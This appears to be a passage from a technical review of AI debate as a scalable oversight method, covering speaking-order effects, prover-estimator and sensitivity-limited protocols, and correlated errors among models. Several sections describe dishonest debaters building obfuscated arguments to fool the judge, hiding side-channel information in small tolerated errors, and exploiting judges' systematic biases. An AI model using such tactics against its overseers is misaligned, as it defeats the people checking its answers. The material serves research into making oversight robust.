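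The reason is that a reply also reveals which replies the second debater did not have. If aspect 2 favoured the second debater, they would have cited it in reply to aspect 1 and won. Citing aspect 3 instead reveals that aspect 2 favours the first debater, who then has two of the five aspects and needs only one of the remaining two for a majority. The chance of that is 75%.

People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, after an opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. They could reply with evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. Someone who replies with Cairo may seem to admit that evidence from Manila, which is closer to Bangkok, would not have helped.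 In another example, the opponent had cited a report on Tuesday's television programmes, and 69% of 58 students thought a report on Wednesday's would be a better reply than one on Thursday's.

So a verdict that depends on order isn't necessarily unreliable. But these inferences work only if the debaters know the listener's rule and play well under it. For example, a second debater who overlooks aspect 2 misleads the listener by citing aspect 3.

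A debate with simple rules can also produce more errors than hearing only one speaker. One such rule requires the second debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. Glazer and Rubinstein calculate that a listener using this rule gets seven of the 32 cases wrong. A listener who heard only one speaker and required two cities from the same group would get only four wrong.

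The listener does much better when the debaters make claims that an opponent can refute. If the first debater must name three aspects as favourable, and the second wins by showing that one of them is not, the listener makes no mistakes. This format allows debaters to make claims they cannot prove. It is closer to what Irving and colleagues proposed than the formats in the table, and it relies on the second debater to find any false claim.

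### Choosing a winner when both sides have plenty to say

Sometimes both sides have more good arguments than the judge has time to hear. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in minimum wages mostly raised or lowered productivity. The politician knows that 32 of 40 increases support one side and eight support the other, but not which side has the 32. Two economists who know all the cases argue opposite sides, and the politician can check only four examples from each. Both economists can always produce four, so counting their examples doesn't help the politician decide who is right.

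The politician can do much better by randomly choosing some sets of examples to count for more. Before the debate, the politician marks about 0.45% of all possible sets of four for each economist and announces that a marked set beats an unmarked one. The politician also randomly picks a winner in advance for every pair of marked sets. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, about 162 of them marked. The other economist can form only 70 sets, and usually none of them is marked. This rule picks the right economist more than 99.99% of the time.

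The calculation assumes that each economist knows which examples the other has. If the weaker side has a marked set, the stronger side needs to choose one that beats it. If the economists don't know each other's examples, the politician can announce a random ranking of all the sets and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The weaker side then wins with probability 70 / (35,960 + 70), or about 0.2%.

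Both rules measure how many arguments each side could have made. The content of the submitted arguments matters only for checking that they are valid. The rules work only if the right side has more valid arguments. That is true by definition in the politician's case, but in other cases a single fact, such as a leak of the test questions, can outweigh a thousand reassuring ones. The judge also has to be able to check the arguments. An AI debater that could produce endless plausible arguments that the judge couldn't verify would look like the economist with 32 examples.

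Heckett and Conitzer also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given debate has a rule that always picks the right winner. In their model, each side makes one move, and both move simultaneously. A debate with several turns fits this model only if every complete plan of replies is treated as a single move, which can make the problem enormous.

### The second speaker's advantage in practice

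Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether speaking second helps actual models. GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. In the sequential format, each debater spoke three times, and the second could read the first's latest speech before replying.

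In five of the six pairs of models that Carro and colleagues studied, the second speaker won significantly more often than the first. Each pair held 290 debates, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if speaking second gave no advantage. A significant result requires a win rate of at least about 55%, and the plotted results are well beyond what chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most lopsided pair, in which o3 won 76% of the sequential debates. A large difference in skill can hide the effect of order because each model spoke second half of the time. If one model had won every debate, the second speaker would have won exactly 145.

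It isn't clear how much of the second speaker's advantage came from order. The first speaker chose which side to argue after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own. It often picked the side this fictional judge would like, leaving the other to the second speaker, but the actual judge did not play that role. The second speaker may therefore often have had the side that the models, and perhaps the actual judge, found more convincing to begin with. Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Assigning the sides at random would separate the two effects. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether the order made the verdicts less accurate.

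In a second format, the debaters wrote their speeches for each round simultaneously, which removed the second speaker's extra chance to reply. The experimenters could also show the judge the same speeches in either order, to even out any preference for the speech it read first or last. In sequential debates, the second speech answers the first and would make no sense before it, so they had to run a new debate with the other model starting.

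Simultaneous speeches still leave the final round unanswered. Both debaters can save a misleading claim for their last speech, so neither has an unfair advantage, but the judge hears two unchallenged claims. Choosing the starting debater at random is also fair, but if the last speaker always wins, the verdict is no better than a coin toss. Running the debate in both orders would at least reveal the problem, because a different side would win each time.

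Having the debaters speak simultaneously can also remove information. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the best rule for simultaneous arguments gets five cases wrong, compared with three for an argument followed by a reply, because a debater's choice of reply can reveal information to the judge. These measures also don't give the debaters more time. In the three-round debate about four tests, the judge would still end at 50% if the debaters spoke simultaneously or swapped sides.

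## What happens to a falsehood that nobody attacks?

Extra turns and a fair speaking order help the judge only if somebody uses a turn to attack the falsehood. In the original three-argument dispute, nobody attacks *c*, the argument that the logs show the developer kept the test set out of training. All of Dung's rules therefore accept *c*, even if it is false. They also accept *a*, the argument that the model is safe because it passed its evaluation, since *c* answers *b*, the charge of a leak.

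### Why changing the acceptance rule does not help

Let *u* be any argument that nobody attacks. Then *u* belongs to the grounded extension and to every other complete extension:

1. Every set defends *u*, because *u* has no attackers.
2. A complete extension contains every argument it defends, so it contains *u*.
3. The grounded extension is itself a complete extension, so it contains *u* too.

The preferred and stable rules give the same result. A stable extension attacks everything outside it, and nothing attacks *u*, so the extension must contain *u*. For the preferred rule, take any admissible set *S* and add *u*. Adding *u* could create a conflict only if *u* attacked a member of *S*, but then *S* would have to attack *u* to defend that member, and nothing attacks *u*. The enlarged set is therefore admissible, so a maximal admissible set must contain *u*.

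The proof depends only on which arguments attack which, so it also holds if *u* is false. In a longer chain than the one in the running example, a single unchallenged falsehood at the end determines the status of every argument before it. The weaker rule that Andrews and colleagues propose does no better, because no set of objections includes an objection to *c*.

The judge could refuse to accept *c* until somebody verifies it, in effect treating the lack of verification as a new attack on *c*. But the same attack applies to every unchecked true argument, so a judge who always used it would accept almost nothing.

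### Why an opponent might stay silent

A falsehood may go unattacked because neither debater knows it is false. In the running example, neither may have seen the public web page that contained the test questions. Shared ignorance is more likely if the debaters are copies of one model. But if the models are very different, the speaker may know about a flaw that the opponent does not. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that debate needs some guarantee that the opponent knows what the speaker knows. Developers might achieve this by using similar models and letting the opponent read the speaker's context or thoughts. Irving expects a much stronger speaker to find arguments that the opponent cannot answer.

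A falsehood can also go unchallenged because neither debater would gain by attacking it. If both sides rely on the same false log entry, neither wants to discredit it. A debater can also lose the debate by objecting. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and the other may stop at any step to dispute the report. The judge upholds the objection only if the report is off by more than a fixed tolerance, and otherwise the objector loses. The first debater can therefore make many small errors that the opponent has no reason to dispute.

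Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use these errors to pass the judge information about something unrelated to the question, without changing the verdict. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Their partial remedy is a consistency check over several rounds, which detects a persistent bias that the opponent's attacks would miss because it is too small to dispute in any single round.

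The judge may also fail to recognise a good attack, and an opponent who expects this has little reason to make one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that proofs about debate usually treat human judgments as correct by definition, although a person can carry out a check wrongly. Its own guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly.

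Systematic bias is harder to deal with than occasional mistakes. One commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. A debater who writes the claims could exploit this. Irving replied that such a bias might lead to the wrong answer even if people judged every branch of the argument, not just those chosen in the debate. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists sufficiently reliable human input among its assumptions.

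Finally, the opponent may know that an argument has a flaw but be unable to find it in time. Theorists have made the most progress on this problem, because changing the debate rules can change which side loses when nobody can find the flaw.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report on debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Such an obfuscated argument has three features:

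- A small number of wrong steps make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is too long for anyone to be likely to find a wrong step by looking at random.
- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater argues that it has prime factors smaller than itself, citing a fast test that shows it is not prime and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them. If the honest debater guesses a range, the dishonest one can split it again. Most of the resulting ranges really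 do contain no factor.

The same trick works in ordinary logic. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* whose truth neither side knows, and asserts both *A* and "if *A* then *F*". In propositional logic, "if *A* then *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two steps is false. It is the second if *A* is true and the first otherwise. The debater can then support each step with two more, chosen so that only one of the new steps is false. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, and checking one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

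The honest debater can still say that one of the steps must be wrong. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. If the judge counts this as a successful attack, long correct arguments fail along with the false ones. If the judge requires an objection to a particular step, every step of the obfuscated argument goes unattacked, and the judge has to accept its conclusion. Checking a few steps helps little, because they will almost certainly be correct even in the obfuscated argument.

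Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA-2048 example would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could probably explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find an error is evidence that the proof is sound. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. They partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. For the most detailed claims, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities was about 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about such a claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

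They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw. This is true if the argument is small, or robust enough that its conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. Two later protocols turn robustness into a mathematical condition.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent does not have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the debater who proposes and defends an answer the prover, and the other the estimator. They play as follows:

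1. The prover answers a yes-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. If these probabilities imply a different probability for the current claim, the prover gains by having named the right direction and loses by having named the wrong one.
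5. The prover chooses a subclaim to be the new current claim, and they return to step 2. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the new estimates.

The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise each round. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer.

Suppose a dishonest prover gives an argument with ten steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator says that exactly one step is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The prover then has to pick a step and say whether 90% is too low or too high. If the prover says it is too low and the judge examines the step, the prover gains 0.1 if the step is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 90% is too high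 also gains nothing on average.

The obfuscation therefore no longer helps the prover. To benefit from it, the prover would have to know something about the steps that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this with reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program probably contains bugs, and the reviewer can say so without pointing to a particular line, even though neither the reviewer nor the program's author knows where the bugs are.

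A dishonest estimator could abuse this freedom. If a true argument has 100 steps and all of them must hold, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. Every estimate is off by only one percentage point, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false. The protocol therefore requires the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are related. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100.

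Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate with *d* levels of subclaims:

- An honest prover who has a ρ-stable argument, and can answer every subclaim in it, receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error.

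A prover who is right 80% of the time can therefore earn at most about 80% of what an honest prover could guarantee, so training for reward should favour correct answers. The second guarantee does not require stability, so obfuscated arguments fail even if they are very unstable. But a true claim also fails if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable, so a claim isn't necessarily false because its prover lost.

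These guarantees are from the July 2026 revision. An earlier version defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

Even the corrected guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructs it using the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

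Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was distinguishing long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol can avoid being fooled by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated, but then it also rejects many honest arguments. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the 2020 examples, and noted that its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

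Barnes would prefer a protocol that shows whether the debaters would know where to find a flaw if one existed. In the RSA-2048 example, their mathematical knowledge lets them check the lemmas in the honest proof quickly but does not help them find factors. Alternatively, obfuscation may be rare in practice. Barnes suggests that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with the comment and said that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

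Mathematical proofs may not need a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit them in a form that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for less precise claims. Computer checking would not help with a long chain of informal reasoning that fails if any one step is wrong.

### Rejecting claims that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a simpler protocol that lets the opponent attack an argument for being too fragile. In the paper's example, a model working on a social science project claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The judge would accept the claim if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported it.

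Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover says 66 of them, or two thirds, support the assumption. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a wrong one. As the number of papers grows, this minimum approaches 1/4, because the prover cites two thirds of all the papers and must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers.

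If the prover instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single error could reverse the majority. A random check might have only a 2% chance of finding that error, and the opponent might have to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under the protocol, the prover loses immediately for relying on such a sensitive claim, so the opponent doesn't have to do this work.

Fractional block sensitivity measures how fragile a claim is. A sensitive block is a set of the prover's answers that would change the overall result if all of them were reversed. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight.

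In the case of 66 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the other papers no weight, makes the total 66/17, or about 3.9, and no other choice of weights gives a lower total. The same calculation works for other claims about the 99 papers:

| Prover's claim | Errors needed to reverse it | Sensitivity | Minimum chance that one check finds an error |
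|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers support it; 66 do | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Most papers support it; 60 do | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| Most papers support it; 50 do | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 papers support it | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Before the debate, the developer sets a limit ρ on the sensitivity. The prover then breaks the question into subclaims and says which are true. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the prover loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the prover must break it down the same way. After *d* levels, a human judges the last subclaim directly, and the prover wins if its answer matches the human's.

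A prover with a false answer loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever its strategy. At each level, reversing all the prover's wrong answers would give the correct result, so those answers form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. The weight of all the answers is at most ρ, so the opponent picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. The prover must then defend a false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* levels, a prover that has not already lost therefore reaches the bottom with a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

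With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance that one debate catches a false answer is 1/64. Three hundred debates would catch it with a probability of about 99%, while checking every branch of an argument with 99 subclaims at each step would require 970,299 human judgments. But the number of debates needed grows quickly with depth. With ten levels, the chance per debate could be less than one in a million.

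Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments and see the answers. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step and the questions at the bottom are all different, a judge who wants to be right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments. In the example with three levels, 99% reliability requires at least 63 judgments. The bound applies even if the judge can see the whole argument and gets help from an honest opponent.

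The low-sensitivity condition is equivalent to ρ-stability, so the new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. Barnes's objection about excluded arguments therefore still applies. But the guarantee now holds for every individual question, and the opponent no longer needs a strategy tailored to a particular prover.

### What the opponent and the prover have to do

The opponent must understand how the subclaims combine, calculate the weights and choose at random as the protocol prescribes, but it does not have to identify which subclaims are false. In the 2018 proof by Irving and colleagues, by contrast, the opponent has to identify the flawed subclaim, which may be much harder than creating it. An opponent could let a false claim survive by always picking subclaims it had identified as true, so the overseer would need to check that the choices were random.

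The honest prover has a harder task, because it has to answer every subclaim correctly. Suppose it says that 66 papers support the assumption when only 60 do. The majority claim is still true, but each random check has a 6/66 chance of finding an error. Sixteen checks have about a 99% chance of catching a false majority claim, but they also have about a 78% chance of finding at least one error in this true one. A single failure is therefore good evidence against the main claim only if the prover should have known all the answers.

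Because the opponent chooses at random, the protocol can also expose mistakes that neither debater has noticed. Suppose the prover supports *c* by claiming that each of 1,000 batches of training data is free of test questions. If the opponent picks the batch with the leaked web page, the judge can search it and find the questions. But *c* is true only if all 1,000 batches are clean, so the sensitivity is 1,000. If the limit on sensitivity is any lower, the prover loses immediately, even if there was no leak.

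The prover could avoid this by citing five separate searches of all the training data and arguing that *c* is true if most of them found nothing. If all five found nothing, three would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so the sensitivity is only 5/3. This argument is robust only if the searches are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say it is an open question whether a human judge can tell when pieces of evidence are independent. If all five searches used the same incomplete list of web pages, the judge would correctly confirm that each one found nothing, and *c* would still stand despite being false.

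## Does a debate between copies of one model add anything?

Two copies of a model learned from the same data and are likely to miss the same things, so the second may add little, just as five searches of one incomplete list of web pages are worth little more than one. Even so, debate between copies is the standard proposal. Irving and colleagues suggested training through self-play, in which one model argues both sides. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) justifies self-play with a proof that, under its protocol, the side with the correct answer can always score higher on average, even with limited computing time.

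### A geometric model of what debaters know

In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Robin Young (not the Young who wrote the notes on argumentation theory) argues that copies of one model gain nothing by debating. Young treats each possible output as a point in a space with many dimensions. A debater can produce only the outputs in its own subspace, a flat region such as a plane. An arrow *w* of length 1 points towards better outputs, as defined by written principles like those used in RLAIF. An output's score is how far it extends along *w*.

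If outputs also have length 1, the best score a debater can reach alone is the length of the shadow that *w* casts on its subspace. Call the better debater's score *K*. The other debater may know about directions outside the better one's subspace. The length of *w*'s shadow on those extra directions is the private information, η. The two shadows are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the best score from pooled knowledge is √(*K*² + η²), and the debate advantage is

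√(*K*² + η²) − *K*

For *K* = 0.6, this gives:

| Private information η | Best pooled score | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The last row is the maximum, because *w* has length 1. When η is small, the advantage is roughly η²/2*K*, so halving the private information cuts it to about a quarter.

For example, suppose two models share general knowledge, but only the first knows medicine and only the second knows law. If a question needs both equally, each model scores 0.71 alone. Together they could score 1, an advantage of 0.29.

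If both debaters have the same subspace, then η = 0 and debate has no advantage over RLAIF. Young calls this same-corpus equivalence and concludes that using the same weights for both debaters removes the advantage. Two models trained separately on the same data could still differ slightly because training involves randomness, but two copies of one model would not.

### When competition stops debaters from pooling knowledge

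Even debaters with different knowledge may not combine it. Young shows this with a game in which each debater either contributes its knowledge to a joint answer or argues only for its own position. Suppose the answer scores 0.85 if both contribute, 0.6 if neither does, and 0.4 if only one does. Each debater's reward is the answer's score, plus a bonus λ if it argues only for its own position. The second debater sees the first's choice before making its own.

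With λ = 0.1, if the first debater contributes, the second does too, because 0.85 is more than 0.4 + 0.1. The first therefore expects 0.85 from contributing and 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 from arguing for itself, so both contribute. With λ = 0.3, the second would still contribute if the first did, but the first gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 by arguing for itself, so neither contributes and the answer scores 0.6. The threshold is λ = 0.25, the difference between the scores when both contribute and when neither does.

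This threshold does not carry over directly to the 2018 game. Young's debaters both benefit from a better joint answer, but a debater in the zero-sum 2018 game shares useful knowledge only if that helps it win.

Cooperation can help a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 either debate or work through their disagreements together before a judge. Cooperation did 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with two stronger ones. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge can check a consensus more easily than it can choose between sophisticated arguments. A judge's difficulty in choosing between arguments is a different problem from debaters withholding knowledge.

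### What the model leaves out

Young assumes that debate reaches the best pooled answer. If each debater argues for an output from its own subspace and the judge picks one of the two, the best possible score is only *K*, so the advantage as Young defines it is zero no matter how much the debaters' knowledge differs. All of the advantage comes from outputs that combine both debaters' knowledge, and a debate that ends with a choice between two answers may not produce such an output.

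The pooling assumption also gives odd results for models that are nearly the same. Suppose each model can move only along a line, and the two lines are two degrees apart. If *w* lies in the plane of the two lines and is almost perpendicular to both, each model alone can score as little as 0.017. But two distinct lines span the whole plane, however close they are, so the formula gives debate a score of 1. Young's result that similar models gain little from debate requires a further assumption about where *w* lies relative to the two subspaces.

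With that assumption, the private information is proportional to tan(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the subspaces. Because tan 45° is 1, the advantage stays bounded as θ approaches 90 degrees, contrary to Young's conclusion that it "grows without bound". At 90 degrees the pooled score is √2 times the score of either model alone, so the gain is at most 41% of that score. The pooled score also can't exceed 1.

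Young's most important omission for oversight is a weak judge. Young's judge scores every output perfectly, and an overseer with such a judge would not need debate. *K* is the best score a model can reach when trained against that judge.

Suppose two copies of a model both know which of 1,000 batches of training data contains leaked test questions. Their knowledge is identical, so η = 0. If one copy says that all the batches are clean, a judge with time to search one batch at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the leak. If the other copy is rewarded for winning and names the batch, the judge can search it and find the questions, even though the second copy knows nothing that the first doesn't.

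Young acknowledges that real judges are imperfect but says noise in their judgments doesn't matter when both debaters have the same knowledge, because debate and RLAIF would converge anyway. This claim is doubtful if the judge makes systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit. Kenton and colleagues used one set of weights for solver and critic, and debate training still reached a higher peak accuracy than RLAIF with the same weaker judge.

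The same-corpus result shows that copies cannot supply facts that neither of them has. Whether a model from another company would supply them depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how far agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is

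(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how much two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The measure uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

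Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The experiments did not include debate.

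*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Accurate models had more correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

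Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges with average error correlation ρ, it is

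*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For these three judges, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. For six frontier judges, including three Gemini models, it is about 1.9. Adding five weaker open-weight judges raised it to 3.8, because the weak and strong judges made different mistakes. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the first three alone. The weaker judges made so many more mistakes that the lower correlation didn't make up for them.

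*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

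These studies measure models that answer separately, but a critic has a different task. A model that would give a wrong answer itself may still find the error when someone rewards it for looking. When Elasky and colleagues used the same model as proposer and critic, the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings.

A majority vote may also miss a correct answer that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Still, a judge who could recognise a sound argument would have had a correct answer to choose from on nearly every question.

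### Discussion compared with voting

Researchers have compared multi-agent discussion with simpler uses of the same models much more often than they have varied the debaters in front of a weak judge. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. In one condition, the final answer was the majority vote of the copies' initial answers. In the others, the copies read one another's responses and revised their own over two, three or five rounds before the final answer.

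| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best form of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On simple arithmetic, Qwen reached 99% with voting and 76% with the form of discussion that had the best average. On the other tasks, the two methods are about level for Qwen, at 73.4% for discussion and 73.2% for voting, but voting stays about two points ahead for Llama.

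Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. After every round, it adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and all five agents start with a weight of 3 on the correct one and 2 on the other. Each is right with probability 3/5 = 0.6, so on average three of the five answers are correct. An agent that sees three correct answers and two wrong ones updates its weights to 6 and 4, and its probability of being right is still 0.6. Depending on the answers it sees, that probability could rise as high as 0.8 or fall as low as 0.3, but the average is 0.6. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

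A majority vote of the five initial answers is right 68% of the time, because the agents' errors are independent. After one round of discussion, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but all of them have updated on the same five answers. If those answers were mostly wrong, every agent is now more likely to be wrong. A vote after the discussion is right 67% of the time, slightly less often than a vote before it.

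The theorem requires each agent's belief in the correct answer to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from. The model also assumes that agents count answers without assessing the reasons for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result with another 2025 theorem, which gives conditions under which discussion beats voting. *When Debate Helps* (2026) treats the martingale as a baseline that real discussions can depart from.

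Several changes would produce such a departure. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift towards the truth if training makes agents' private critiques favour correct answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets an upward drift by having agents weigh answers by confidence, provided that confident answers are more often correct. Choi and colleagues also tested an artificial version in which an agent that reached the correct answer could not abandon it. On formal logic questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. So debate could improve accuracy if agents can recognise correct answers.

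### Discussion compared with revising alone

Discussion gives a model other agents' arguments to read and another chance to think. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects using teams of ten copies over three rounds. In one condition, each copy read the other nine's answers and shortened reasoning before revising. In another, each copy revised its answer without seeing the others. Both conditions ended with a vote.

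| Test and model | Discussion | Revising alone | Tokens per problem: discussion | Tokens per problem: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
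| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and logic. Discussion was less accurate in every row and used two to three times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The differences for Llama were not statistically significant.

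Qwen scored higher on GSM-Hard after reading other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than after reading their reasoning about the problem at hand (58.8%). On the same test, Ministral abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading the other copies' responses. At least one Ministral agent had the right answer on 53% of the problems, but the team's vote was right on only 20.7%.

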